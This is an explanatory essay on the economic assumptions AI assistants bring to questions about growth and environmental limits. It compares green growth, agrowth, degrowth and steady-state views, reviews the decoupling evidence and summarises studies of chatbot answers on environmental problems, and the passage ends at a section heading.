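# Which economic assumptions AI assistants bring to questions about growth and limits

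## The dispute over economic growth, and how an assistant can take a side in it

Economic growth is a rise in what an economy produces. Economists usually measure it by inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the goods and services a country produces in a year. For more than fifty years economists and ecologists, and more recently climate-policy researchers, have disagreed about whether rich countries can keep growing without ruining the environment they depend on, and whether they should try. People now ask AI assistants like ChatGPT about these questions. Such assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. An assistant can take a side without saying anything false, because the parties start from different assumptions about what an economy is and what it is for.

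If a student asks an assistant whether the economy can keep growing forever on a finite planet, one competent answer is that it probably can, because growth comes more from ideas than from materials. The economist Paul Romer makes this case in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth* by comparing production to cooking. If growth meant only more of the same cooking, people would eventually run short of ingredients and suffer intolerable pollution. In his reading of history, growth comes from better recipes, which draw more value from each unit of raw material and generally have fewer side effects. To show how many recipes remain, he estimates that mixtures of just four chemical elements in simple proportions number about 330 billion, and that laboratories testing a thousand a day would need nearly a million years to try them all. His view is close to the mainstream account. The Nobel Prize's *From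 stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background paper to that year's economics prize, attributes two centuries of growth to new technologies displacing old ones.

An equally competent answer is that the economy cannot keep growing, at least physically. In *The Economics of the Steady State*, the ecological economist Herman Daly (1974) treated the economy as a subsystem of the earth, which does not grow. The economy takes in concentrated energy and materials and returns waste. Daly called this flow throughput and argued that it must stay well within what the earth can supply and absorb. Technology can replace one resource with another, but he saw no substitute for usable energy and matter in general.

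The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because Romer is writing about value and Daly about physical quantities. Daly even allowed that anyone who redefined growth as an increase in nonmaterial services was free to argue that it could continue forever, since his own argument was about physical stocks. How far value can rise while throughput falls is partly an empirical question. But a student who gets only one of these answers won't learn from it that the other exists.

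### Four positions on growth

Green growth is the view that GDP can keep rising while environmental damage falls fast enough. It relies on decoupling, which is relative when GDP grows faster than resource use or emissions, and absolute when GDP grows while they fall. Governments and international bodies are its main supporters. According to the OECD's *What is green growth and how can it help deliver sustainable development?*, 34 countries signed a declaration in favour of it in 2009. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, accepts that other assets can replace natural ones only up to a point, and that a focus on GDP overlooks what natural assets contribute to wealth and health.

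Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to plan a fair reduction of production and consumption. The economic anthropologist Jason Hickel defines it as a planned reduction of energy and resource use that also lowers inequality and improves wellbeing, which he distinguishes from a recession. Jeroen van den Bergh (2011), in *Environment versus growth*, examined five common interpretations of the word and concluded that it was ambiguous and confusing. Giorgos Kallis (2017) objected that van den Bergh was attacking degrowth in the narrow sense of a fall in GDP, which is not what its advocates mean by it. An assistant that defines degrowth as "shrinking GDP" is therefore using a definition that its advocates reject, even if lower production would probably reduce GDP as well. Degrowth has its base in universities and social movements. In *Reviewing studies of degrowth*, Savin and van den Bergh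 compared author affiliations across 561 studies, and the UK, Spain and Germany led by a wide margin.

Agrowth is van den Bergh's own alternative. The "a" works as it does in "agnostic": policymakers should ignore GDP, pursue welfare and environmental goals directly, and accept whatever growth rate results. Van den Bergh (2018) explains in *Agrowth instead of anti- and pro-growth* that periods of high, low, zero and negative growth could follow one another. He opposes making growth an unconditional goal but does not object to growth itself. Much of his case is that GDP measures welfare poorly. For example, GDP leaves out unpaid work and pollution damage but counts spending on cleanup.

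A steady-state economy, in Daly's definition, keeps constant stocks of people and of physical goods, at some chosen level, with as little throughput as possible. He wrote its measure of success as a product of two ratios:

service ÷ throughput = (service ÷ stock) × (stock ÷ throughput)

"Service" is the satisfaction people get from the stock. Progress means getting more use out of the same goods, or making goods that last longer and so need less material to maintain. Technology keeps changing, and the chosen level can change too. Daly proposed that the government limit throughput by auctioning quotas on resource extraction. He also proposed tradable birth licences and minimum and maximum incomes. The position's supporters are mainly ecological economists, and the advocacy group CASSE campaigns for it.

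Post-growth is an umbrella term that covers degrowth and the steady state. Its central idea, according to *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel and O'Neill, 2025), is to replace the goal of higher GDP with that of human wellbeing within planetary boundaries, the environmental limits within which human activity is thought to be safe. *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers* (King, Savin and Drews) also includes agrowth under the term, but the list in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) does not mention it.

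In late 2021, King and colleagues surveyed 764 researchers who had published on climate policy. They placed 27% in the green growth group, 45% in the agrowth group and 28% in the degrowth group. Economists and engineers were the most favourable to green growth, though ecological economists were among the most sceptical. About 86% of researchers from the European Union were in the agrowth or degrowth group, while more than half of those from outside the OECD supported green growth.

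These shares deserve some caution, because only about 5% of the addresses contacted produced a response and the respondents did not choose their own labels. A statistical procedure grouped them by their agreement with three statements: that growth is essential to life satisfaction, that it is necessary to pay for environmental protection, and that rich countries may have to give it up so that poor people can reach a fair standard of living. None of these statements directly addresses whether GDP can rise while emissions fall. In earlier surveys that van den Bergh reports, green growth was the most popular position among both scientists and citizens. Still, it seems that there is no single expert view for an assistant to pass on, and that the majority view depends on which experts are asked.

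### Disputes about facts and disputes between paradigms

Some of this disagreement is about contested facts, which more or better evidence could settle by standards both sides accept. For example, many people believe that GDP growth is necessary for full employment. Van den Bergh considers the evidence for this weak, because the relationship between GDP and employment varies and causation may run the other way, from more jobs to a higher GDP. An economist who disagrees with him can reply with better data or a better way of separating cause from effect.

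Other parts of the disagreement are harder to settle because the sides differ over economic paradigms as well as facts. An economic paradigm is a shared set of assumptions, methods and goals that determines which economic questions and evidence count. The standard example concerns natural capital, such as forests, fish stocks, mineral deposits and a stable climate. "Weak sustainability", which comes from mainstream neoclassical economics, holds that machines and skills can replace natural capital, so a country that runs down its forests while building enough factories and schools may be no worse off. "Strong sustainability" holds that they can't replace it, because natural capital supports life in ways that nothing else does. In *Weak versus strong sustainability*, Neumayer (2025) shows that the right policies differ radically depending on which view is more plausible.

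In *Introduction and overview*, the opening chapter of that book, Neumayer (2025) concludes that neither paradigm can be conclusively falsified. One reason is presumably that the claim concerns what future technology will be able to replace, which nobody can observe yet. He still finds weak sustainability more plausible for the supply of natural resources, and strong sustainability more plausible for environmental amenities and for nature's capacity to absorb pollution. So evidence can make one side more credible on a particular point without ending the dispute.

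Disagreement about method can look like disagreement about quality. Savin and van den Bergh found that almost 90% of the 561 degrowth studies they reviewed offered opinion in place of analysis. By their count, only 17 used an original theoretical or empirical model, and another 54 analysed quantitative or qualitative data. Van den Bergh developed a rival position, but the counts are easy to check. How much they should lower a reader's opinion of degrowth depends partly on whether the reader accepts formal models and data analysis as the test of a new field. Savin and van den Bergh cite two possible explanations for the lack of theoretical models: degrowth supporters reject formal methods on ideological grounds, and existing growth models leave out degrowth strategies.

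### Where a model's defaults come from

A model's default is the viewpoint expressed or implied in its answers when the user has not specified one. Defaults form in stages, starting with pre-training, in which developers train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The model learns facts and grammar this way, and also associations. If most of the articles it learns from report a fall in GDP as bad news, it will tend to do the same, even though no one decided that it should.

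In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models compare several answers to the same request. They then adjust the model to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. A rater who likes confident, practical advice may reward an answer that takes growth for granted, and one who cares about fairness may reward an answer that puts inequality first.

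*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* is one attempt to trace opinions back to these sources.

The 2025 study compares the political leaning of several open-source models' training data with the models' stances on eight policy issues. The correlation was very strong (0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match), and the pre-training data held 1.7 to 2.7 times as much content with a political leaning as the post-training data. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that the data caused the stances. But a strong correlation is what we would expect if models absorb opinions from their training text.

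Finally, instructions can change a model's answers without any new training. The company that offers an assistant usually begins each conversation with a text that the user does not normally see. This text gives directions on tone, format and sometimes how to handle controversial subjects. The user can add directions too, such as a request to answer as an ecological economist would. One model can therefore behave differently in two products, and a researcher who questions it directly, without the company's text, may get different answers from those an ordinary user sees.

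### Five ways an answer can carry a paradigm

Readers have the hardest time noticing when an assistant takes a side by leaving something out. If a user asks how a rich country could cut its emissions, an assistant might list carbon taxes, renewable energy and more efficient buildings. These are all sensible, but if the list never mentions consuming less, the assistant has kept to one side of the dispute. The same is true of an answer that lists only cuts in consumption and leaves out cleaner technology, which keeps to the other side.

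Framing is the way an answer states the problem. The Nobel Prize's *Economic Sciences 2025* (2025), a set of slides for schools, defines growth as an increase in the value of what a country produces, then adds that, simply put, growth means that "people's living conditions improve". The addition is a claim about the effects of growth, which van den Bergh disputes for rich countries, but the slides present it to pupils as part of the definition. The prize committee was more careful elsewhere, and Scienceline quotes its warning that sustained growth is not the same as sustainable growth. Framing also affects which remedy seems obvious. A tax is the obvious remedy if pollution is a matter of wrong prices. But if the whole economy is too large for the earth, as Daly argued, a tax only changes the mix of what is produced, and the remedy is a limit on total extraction.

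An assistant can take a side in the dispute through the growth rate it assumes. Emissions equal GDP multiplied by carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of GDP, so any estimate of how fast carbon intensity must fall depends on a growth rate. Van den Bergh calculates that to keep warming to 2°C, carbon intensity has to fall by about 80% by 2050, or 4.4% a year, if GDP per person grows by 1.5% a year. With zero growth, it has to fall by 67%, or 2.9% a year. An assistant that uses the 1.5% without saying so raises the required annual fall by about half and presents the result as a fact about the climate. One that uses zero without saying so makes the task look easier and skips the question of how a country would manage without growth.

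An assistant has to weight outcomes whenever it compares different kinds, for example when a user asks which of two policies is better and one raises GDP while the other protects a wetland. Daly argued that declining to rank people's wants is itself a value judgement. He distinguished wants that people have regardless of how others live from wants whose satisfaction makes them feel superior to others. Conventional theory counts both as equally legitimate, which many economists regard as a way of avoiding a value judgement.

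An assistant can take a side by treating one view as normal and another as a departure that needs defending, for example by calling green growth realistic and degrowth radical. That description is fair if judged by government policy, but the two views had almost equal support among the climate-policy researchers King and colleagues surveyed. Daly considered the steady state normal and growth a temporary passage from one steady state to another.

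### Two hypotheses about what models assume

One hypothesis is that models default to mainstream assumptions about growth: it will continue, it is desirable, and technology and prices will deal with the damage. Van den Bergh observes that news media and education constantly present growth as imperative, and models could plausibly pick up these assumptions because they learn from a great deal of such material. O'Neill and colleagues go further and argue that AI built in a growth-oriented economy will inherit growth as a goal.

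The rival hypothesis is that models lean towards environmental and egalitarian goals, if necessary at the expense of growth. *Left Leaning Models* (2025), a study of the assumptions that models bring to economic policy, has a version of this hypothesis in its title. The hypothesis also fits with a wider literature on left-leaning or progressive views in language models.

These hypotheses can both be partly true of the same model. A model could assume 2% growth in every forecast and still rank emissions or inequality above GDP when a user asks it to choose a policy. How a model weighs outcomes is therefore weak evidence of which numbers it assumes, or of what it leaves out when it answers in its own words.

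## Can an economy keep growing on a finite planet? What is known and what is assumed

This question combines several kinds of claims. Whether a country's emissions fell while its GDP rose can be measured. Predicting what happens when a resource becomes scarce requires a model of how people and firms respond. Judging whether emissions are falling fast enough requires choosing a standard, and whether more GDP is worth having depends on values. An assistant can easily mix all of these in one confident paragraph, as writers on both sides of the dispute have done since 1972.

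### *The Limits to Growth* and its critics

In March 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published *The Limits to Growth*, a short book commissioned by the Club of Rome, a private group of scientists, business people and officials. They had built World3, a computer model of the world, using a method Jay Forrester had developed at MIT. In this method, the modeller writes down how quantities affect one another, including feedback loops and delays, and the computer calculates the consequences step by step.

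World3 tracks population, industrial output, food production, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Growth comes from two feedback loops. More people have more children, and more industrial output allows more factories to be built. In the model, nonrenewable resources are a single finite stock, large enough to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. As the stock shrinks, extracting the rest takes a growing share of capital, which leaves less for new factories. Eventually factories wear out faster than they are replaced. Industrial output then falls, and farming and health care fall with it because they depend on industrial goods. Population keeps rising for a while and then drops as death rates climb.

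That was the "standard run", in which people carry on much as before and the decline comes in the 21st century. The team then changed the assumptions. With twice the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. With ample resources and much cleaner production, farmland ran short. The team got a stable world only by combining better technology with a deliberate halt to the growth of population and industrial capital, and it was no longer stable when they delayed these policies until 2000.

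*The Limits to Growth* (1972) includes a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing exponentially. It gives 20 years for oil, or 50 if reserves turned out to be five times larger. Many people mistake the 20-year figure for a prediction that oil would run out by 1992. No run of the model showed the world collapsing before 2000, so an assistant that says the book's forecasts had failed by then is making a factual error.

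Economists had better objections. In 1973 William Nordhaus reviewed World2, Forrester's earlier version of the model, under the title *Measurement without Data*. He complained that Forrester had not estimated the relationships in World2 from evidence, and found that the results changed drastically once he allowed for technical progress and substitution. Robert Solow argued in the same year that the collapse followed directly from the assumptions. World3 contains no prices. In a market, a scarce resource becomes more expensive, so users economise, firms look for new deposits, and inventors can make money from alternatives. Solow also asked why output per unit of resources should not keep rising, as output per worker had done for generations.

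The price argument works best for resources that somebody owns and sells. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so no price rises as it fills with carbon dioxide, and most economists accept that governments have to set one through a tax or a limit on emissions. Nordhaus shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics for bringing climate change into the analysis of long-run growth. In a second critique of the Meadows team, published in 1992, he estimated that resource and environmental constraints would slow world growth by less than half a percentage point a year, which is much too little to end it.

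Later researchers compared the runs with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data fitted the standard run best. With newer data, Gaya Herrington (2021) found the closest fit with two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with very rapid technical progress. Growth stops in both, but only the run with doubled resources ends in collapse. These comparisons show that the model's growth phase was realistic. They provide little evidence about the decline, because the runs lie so close together until about 2020 that researchers could hardly have distinguished them using the data.

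### How far capital can replace nature

Solow's argument depends on how easily machines, buildings and skills can replace natural resources. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of capital to resources when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, production can continue without the resource. If it is below 1, each unit of the resource can support only a limited amount of output, so a finite stock yields a finite total. Without technical progress, production must then eventually dwindle. Solow wrote in 1974 that exhausting natural resources would inevitably be catastrophic unless substitution was easy.

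Much of the theory uses the borderline case, an elasticity of exactly 1. With the number of workers held fixed, the formula is:

output = A × capitalᵃ × resourcesᵇ

A stands for technology, and a and b measure how strongly output responds to capital and resources, respectively. Solow proved that even without technical progress, a society can maintain constant consumption forever from a finite stock of resources, provided that a is larger than b and the society invests enough. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.05, the formula implies that an economy that halves its resource use needs only 12% more capital to keep output the same. With a thousandth of the resources, it would need slightly more than three times the capital.

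Ecological economists think that last result shows the formula is wrong. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who taught Daly, argued that capital and labour transform materials, so they can't replace them. Daly gave the example of a cook baking a cake. According to the formula, the cook could keep using less flour and fewer eggs if he had a big enough kitchen, though building the kitchen takes materials too. This directly challenges Romer's comparison of growth with better recipes, since even the best recipe needs ingredients. Joseph Stiglitz, whom Daly criticised together with Solow, replied that such models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years. If so, the two sides are closer than they appear, because a formula can be a fair approximation for a few decades without supporting the claim that growth can continue forever.

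Research on energy gives the ecological side some support. *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use, and emissions* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) examined 835 studies, selected from more than 11,000 references. A small group of these studies measures exergy, the mechanical work that a quantity of energy could perform. A kilowatt-hour of electricity has an exergy of one kilowatt-hour, but the same amount of heat at 80°C, in surroundings at 20°C, has an exergy of only 0.17 kilowatt-hours. "Useful" exergy is what remains after engines, heaters and lamps have converted the fuel. GDP has grown faster than primary energy, the energy in fuels and other sources before conversion, but the studies found no lasting decoupling from useful exergy. Haberl and colleagues conclude that GDP can decouple from primary energy only as far as conversion becomes more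 efficient, and the studies they reviewed found that these efficiency gains had slowed since the 1970s.

Physics limits conversion efficiency, so this relationship would seriously constrain growth if it held in future. It may not hold, since the evidence for it comes from a few exergy studies of past data from a small number of countries. Statistical tests in the much larger literature on primary energy also give conflicting results about whether energy use drives GDP or the reverse.

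### The arithmetic of continued growth

At 3% a year, GDP doubles about every 23 years and grows about 19-fold in a century. For throughput, the flow of energy and materials, to stay constant over that century, throughput per unit of GDP has to fall to about a nineteenth of its present level. After a thousand years, GDP would be about seven trillion times larger. Growth can therefore continue forever only if people can keep finding new value in a fixed flow of energy and materials. Evidence from the past two centuries cannot settle whether they can, though it may be quite reasonable to expect them to do so for the next fifty years.

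For emissions, the useful calculation covers a much shorter period. Since emissions equal GDP times carbon intensity, the two annual rates combine like this:

required fall in intensity = 1 − (1 − cut in emissions) ÷ (1 + GDP growth)

If emissions must fall by 7% a year while GDP grows by 2.5%, emissions per unit of GDP must fall by 1 − 0.93 ÷ 1.025, or about 9.3% a year. With zero growth, they must fall by 7% a year. Growth raises the required rate by about a third in this example, but most of the reduction would be needed even without growth. The formula takes both rates as given. If growth funds faster investment in clean energy, or a recession delays that investment, the calculation overstates how much zero growth would help.

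### What has happened to emissions

For most of the past sixty years the world achieved only relative decoupling. Haberl and colleagues cite figures showing that between 1960 and 2014 GDP grew by 3.5% a year and CO2 emissions by 2.5%. From 2000 to 2014 both grew by 2.8% a year, so there was not even relative decoupling.

The last decade looks better. George Smeeton reports in *Paris Agreement at ten* that the world economy has grown by just under 28% since 2015 and annual CO2 emissions by 1.17%. These figures imply that carbon intensity fell by 2–3% a year, far less than the 9.3% in the example above. Some of the improvement comes from land use. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that emissions from deforestation and similar changes were about 21% lower in 2016–25 than in the decade before.

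The Global Carbon Project, an international research team, projects in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes, but that total CO2 emissions, which include land use, will rise from 42.8 to a record 43.3 billion tonnes. Neither number is strong evidence of a change in trend. The projection for fossil emissions ranges from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, and the expected fall is due in large part to the Iran conflict, which disrupted oil supplies. Fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia, linked to El Niño, account for most of the rise from land use. A better sign of structural change is that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief.

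Absolute decoupling is now common among individual countries. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing between 2016 and 2025, nearly twice as many as in the previous decade. The Global Carbon Project counted 35 such countries in the previous year's edition of the same research, and they produced about 27% of the world's fossil emissions.

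Other counts differ because researchers set different conditions. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), a report by the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British think tank, compared emissions and GDP in 113 countries between 2015 and 2023. It found absolute decoupling in 43 of them, which account for 46% of world GDP and 36% of emissions. Its classification requires only that emissions fell and GDP rose over the whole period, so a country with a tiny reduction in emissions counts as much as one with a large reduction.

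The main dispute about these counts concerns imports. Territorial emissions are those released within a country's borders. Consumption-based emissions add what was released abroad to make the country's imports and subtract what it released to make its exports. In *A response to Corinne Le Quéré*, the degrowth economist Timothée Parrique examined a recent claim that 59 countries had cut fossil emissions while growing between 2019 and 2025. He found consumption data for 35 of them. In nine of those, consumption-based emissions rose between 2019 and 2024 while territorial emissions fell. The increases ranged from 1% in Switzerland to 24% in Luxembourg.

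His objection is credible for those nine countries, but most of the 35 are not on his list. He also measured all greenhouse gases, while the original claim covered only fossil CO2, so some of the difference may come from methane and other gases. An assistant can safely say that dozens of countries have cut territorial emissions while growing, and that in many of them consumption-based emissions fell too. Some rich countries have merely moved their emissions abroad in some periods, but this is not true of rich countries in general.

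### Whether the fall is fast enough

Absolute decoupling can occur but still be too slow. In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) examined 36 high-income countries for steady falls in consumption-based CO2 emissions alongside uninterrupted GDP growth between 2013 and 2019, a period they chose to avoid the financial crisis and the pandemic. Eleven qualified, including the UK, Germany, France, Canada and Australia.

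Vogel and Hickel then calculated how fast each country should cut emissions. They divided the global carbon budget, the amount of CO2 that people can still emit with a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C, among countries in proportion to population, and worked out the path that would keep each country within its share. On average, the eleven countries had cut emissions by 1.6% a year, but staying within their shares would have required cuts of 30% a year by 2025 and 38% by 2030. At the rates they had achieved, they would need more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95%, and would use 27 times their remaining shares on the way.

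A second version of the test used 1.7°C, which is closer to the weakest reading of the Paris Agreement. Decoupling, measured as the annual fall in carbon intensity, would still have had to become almost four times faster by 2025 and five times faster by 2030. Some countries came much closer than others. The UK would have had to double its rate of emission cuts by 2025. Both the UK and Sweden start from relatively low emissions per person.

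The measured rates are facts, and they are hard to reconcile with any claim that rich countries are already on course for 1.5°C. Vogel and Hickel also conclude that these countries' achievements cannot legitimately be called green. That conclusion assumes that the remaining carbon budget should be shared equally per person, which is a view about fairness. They describe equal shares as a minimum because the rule ignores past emissions, and counting those would leave rich countries with even less. Someone who thinks that countries should share the effort according to cost, or that 2°C is the realistic target, can accept every measurement in the study and still reject the conclusion. The 1.5°C test has also become much harder to pass since 2023. The Global Carbon Project puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of current emissions, so almost any plausible plan for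 a rich country now fails the test, with or without growth.

The study also provides weaker evidence about growth than its conclusion suggests. To stay within its 1.5°C share, the UK needed to cut emissions by 16% a year by 2025. Its carbon intensity had been falling by 5.3% a year. If its economy kept growing as before, that rate had to rise to 17.4%, about 3.3 times the earlier rate. Even with zero growth, it would have had to rise to 16%, about 3 times the earlier rate.

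Vogel and Hickel reject this way of testing their alternative. They argue that post-growth policy can't be modelled by lowering GDP while keeping the rate of decoupling fixed, because the policy would cut particular things, such as air travel and large cars, and so lower carbon intensity too. They cite a scenario in which 30 European countries stay within their combined share of the 1.5°C carbon budget by halving their energy demand by 2050, with about half of that cut coming from lower consumption. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on a scenario instead of a measured rate. No rich country has tried such a programme, so the evidence that green growth has been too slow is much stronger than the evidence that post-growth policy would be faster. Supporters of green growth also rely on scenarios, nearly all mainstream versions of which assume that rich countries keep growing, and an assistant's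 energy forecast can include that assumption unnoticed.

### Material use

Evidence about emissions does not carry over to materials. A country can replace coal with solar power and get the same electricity with far less CO2, but it has no comparable replacement for most of its sand, steel and timber. Haberl and colleagues found that world material use grew more slowly than GDP for some decades after 1970, then sped up to a similar pace from about 2000. Few countries reduced their material use, and those that did generally had very low growth or a recession. When researchers counted the materials used abroad to make a country's imports, apparent decoupling often disappeared.

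To compare indicators, the team calculated elasticities over ten-year periods, meaning the percentage by which resource use or emissions change when GDP rises by 1%. A value below 1 means relative decoupling, and below 0 means absolute decoupling. In the higher-income group, the median for territorial CO2 was 0.4. Of that group's consumption-based measures, material use had the highest values, well above those for CO2. The material figures cover only 2004 to 2013, a period of very rapid construction in China.

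More recent data show that material extraction is still rising. The UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* puts it at about 107 billion tonnes in 2024, up from 30 billion in 1970. Extraction grew by 2.3% a year over that period, somewhat slower than GDP, so the world has relative decoupling for materials but no sign of absolute decoupling. It is less clear how much this matters, because tonnes are a crude measure of damage. A tonne of gravel counts the same as a tonne of copper ore, though mining the ore may do far more harm.

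### The post-growth reviews and their critics

In their 2025 review, Kallis and colleagues argue for post-growth on the grounds that further growth in rich countries may not be environmentally sustainable, may no longer make people better off, and may not be achievable. The second and third reasons don't depend on decoupling. Much of the research they describe is about how a country could do without growth when its jobs, pensions and public finances currently rely on it. In a 2020 simulation of France, for example, Simone D'Alessandro and colleagues found that a degrowth programme with strong social policies reduced both emissions and inequality but increased public deficits. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that the politics of such a transition, and its effects on poorer countries, remain open questions.

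In their 2024 review, Savin and van den Bergh criticized the quality of degrowth studies as well as how few used models or analyzed data. They found that the studies with data often had small or unrepresentative samples, and that many dealt with local projects whose lessons for a whole economy were unclear. Of the few studies on public support, most, including the most solid ones, concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible. This last finding seems the most damaging to measures that would need voters' consent, although political feasibility can change.

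One reply is that a search for papers on degrowth misses related modelling published under other names. Arthur Lauer and colleagues (2025) compared several dozen modelling studies of degrowth and post-growth, many more than the 17 that Savin and van den Bergh counted. More models do not remove the difficulty that critics found in World3, because the results for a simulated France also depend on what its modellers assume. But most of the evidence on emissions and materials comes from researchers outside the degrowth literature, so weak methods in that literature don't count against that evidence.

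Researchers who study decoupling have accepted green growth more readily than degrowth. Haberl and colleagues classified how a random sample of 125 of their 835 studies treated growth. They placed 64% in the green growth category and only 3% in a degrowth category that also included agrowth, and most of the rest didn't discuss cutting resource use or emissions. Many authors who had found little or no absolute decoupling still recommended efficiency, renewable energy and carbon pricing, and fewer than 2% of the papers mentioned absolute reductions in resource use or emissions. These recommendations may be right, but they did not follow from the findings, and a model trained on such papers could learn to treat them as if they did.

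### Sorting the claims

The table sorts nine common claims by what it would take to settle them. The last column notes where a claim partly belongs in a second category.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* predicted collapse before 2000 | Settled: false | The standard run has the decline in the 21st century |
| Some countries have cut emissions while their GDP grew | Settled: true | About 40 did so significantly in 2016–2025, and some also cut consumption-based emissions |
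| World GDP growth no longer raises CO2 emissions | Open to evidence | Emissions have nearly levelled off, but the total is heading for a record in 2026 |
| Rich countries can grow and still cut emissions several times faster than they have so far | Open to evidence | Clean technology is spreading quickly, but no country has sustained the necessary rates |
| World material use can fall while GDP grows | Open to evidence | It has not happened so far, and the past cannot rule it out |
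| Growth will end in collapse this century | Depends on modelling assumptions | The result changes with assumptions about resources, prices and technology |
| GDP can grow forever | Depends on modelling assumptions | It requires unlimited gains in value from a limited flow of energy and materials |
| Decoupling in rich countries is too slow to count as green | Depends on values | The rates are measured, but the temperature target and each country's fair share are choices |
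| Rich countries should stop pursuing growth | Depends on values | Evidence on decoupling and wellbeing matters, but people also weigh income, equality and nature differently |

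## Four chatbots questioned about nine environmental problems

People who claim that chatbots avoid degrowth most often cite *Does artificial intelligence bias perceptions of environmental challenges?*, which Hamish van der Ven and colleagues at the University of British Columbia published in *Environmental Research Letters* in December 2024. The study is largely about what chatbots leave out, and its description of their answers in 2023 is plausible. It makes a weaker case that the omissions amount to bias, which depends on what a good answer would have contained.

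### How the study worked

The team wrote 14 questions about the definition, evidence, causes, consequences and possible solutions of an environmental problem. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), a magazine report on the study, three researchers separately asked four chatbots these questions about each of nine problems: climate change, biodiversity loss, deforestation, air pollution, water scarcity, ocean acidification, soil erosion, fisheries decline and marine plastic pollution. This produced 1,512 answers. The chatbots were ChatGPT and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Claude Instant and Claude 2 from Anthropic. The team wanted to know whether more than one company's chatbots were biased, and whether newer versions were less biased than older ones.

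The researchers then did a content analysis, reading the chatbots' answers and labeling them using a list of kinds of bias they had compiled from earlier research. They also counted particular words. For example, to see whom the chatbots blamed, they counted the actors named in answers to three prompts: who causes the problem, who is most responsible for it, and a follow-up asking the chatbot to be more specific and name names.

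The sample is effectively smaller than 1,512 answers, because the three answers a chatbot gave to the same question are likely to be similar. There are only 504 combinations of question, problem and chatbot, and most have little to do with growth. An answer that defines ocean acidification without mentioning degrowth hasn't omitted anything, so only the answers about causes and solutions are useful evidence of whether chatbots leave degrowth out.

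### What the answers contained

In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Van der Ven writes that the chatbots mostly proposed mild changes, such as wider use of sustainable technologies and more public awareness and education. He says they avoided references to "rethinking infinite economic growth" and to dismantling colonialism. He gives no count for growth in this summary, so "avoided" could mean that the idea never came up or came up occasionally. He reports that the term "environmental justice" was missing from nearly all the answers.

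The chatbots held governments responsible far more often than businesses or financial organisations. They gave businesses some of the blame for causing problems, but investors very little. Their solutions emphasised governments and public policy and rarely mentioned businesses or investors. Van der Ven concludes that such answers obscure the accountability of powerful entities. That is debatable, since governments are powerful too, and some of the largest oil and coal producers are state-owned. Word counts also don't show whether an answer blames a government for its own emissions or for failing to regulate companies.

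The chatbots often described Indigenous peoples as vulnerable but wrote little about women or Black communities. They relied mainly on quantitative information from scientists in industrialised countries, who were disproportionately men, and played down local and Indigenous knowledge.

The newer chatbots were just as biased as the older ones by the team's measures. This is weak evidence about the long-term trend, because the versions were only months apart. GPT-4, for example, came out less than four months after ChatGPT.

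Van der Ven told Anthropocene he was surprised by how much the chatbots recommended public awareness and education, despite what he called overwhelming evidence that awareness doesn't work. Whether awareness campaigns reduce emissions is a disputed empirical question. If he is right, the chatbots gave poor advice by standards that supporters of green growth and degrowth share.

### Climate stories written by ChatGPT

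In a second content analysis, *In the end, the story of climate change was one of hope*, Sommer and von Querfurth (2024) asked the free version of ChatGPT in March 2023 to "Write a story on climate change". They chose this generic prompt because they thought ordinary users would write something similar. They stopped after 14 stories of about 380 words each, when further stories added nothing new. They developed most of their categories while reading the stories, whereas van der Ven's team started from a list of biases.

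All 14 stories begin with "Once upon a time" and have much the same plot. People damage a flourishing planet, for example by burning fossil fuels and cutting down forests. Disasters follow. Eventually citizens, companies and governments work together to adopt renewable energy and clean technology, and the planet heals. Only one story lacks this happy ending. Sommer and von Querfurth classify the plot as "ecological modernisation", an approach, close to green growth, in which technology reduces the damage and the economic system stays as it is.

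None of the 14 stories mentions degrowth, capitalism, economic growth or industrial farming. They name activists, companies, governments and scientists among those who deal with climate change, but identify those responsible for it simply as "humans" or "the people of the world". Sommer describes the stories as "de-politicized" in TU Dortmund University's *How ChatGPT Reports on Climate Change*. The stories do include overconsumption among the causes, and their characters drive less, save water and avoid waste. However, they present using less as a personal choice, not as a change in how the economy works.

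The chatbots assigned blame differently in the two studies, probably because the prompts differed. Van der Ven's team asked who was responsible and pressed for names, and the chatbots identified responsible actors. The story prompts in the other study didn't ask ChatGPT to assign responsibility, and it wrote about humanity in general.

A 380-word fairy tale is also weak evidence of a view on economic growth, since many human writers given the same instruction would leave out GDP too. The researchers learned more by changing the prompt. In November 2023 they checked that the original prompt still produced much the same narrative, then generated five stories with "Tell us a story about climate justice". The plot stayed the same, but vulnerable communities now suffered most, villagers bore the consequences of actions by people they had never met, and in one story a wealthy elite lived in climate-controlled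 luxury. When the researchers tried the phrase "climate catastrophe" in a pretest, none of the stories ended happily.

So the model could write about injustice, and did when a word in the prompt called for it. "Degrowth" would probably have had a similar effect, but the researchers did not try it. What a model includes without being asked still matters, though, because users can't ask by name for an idea they have never heard of.

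### Omission needs a baseline

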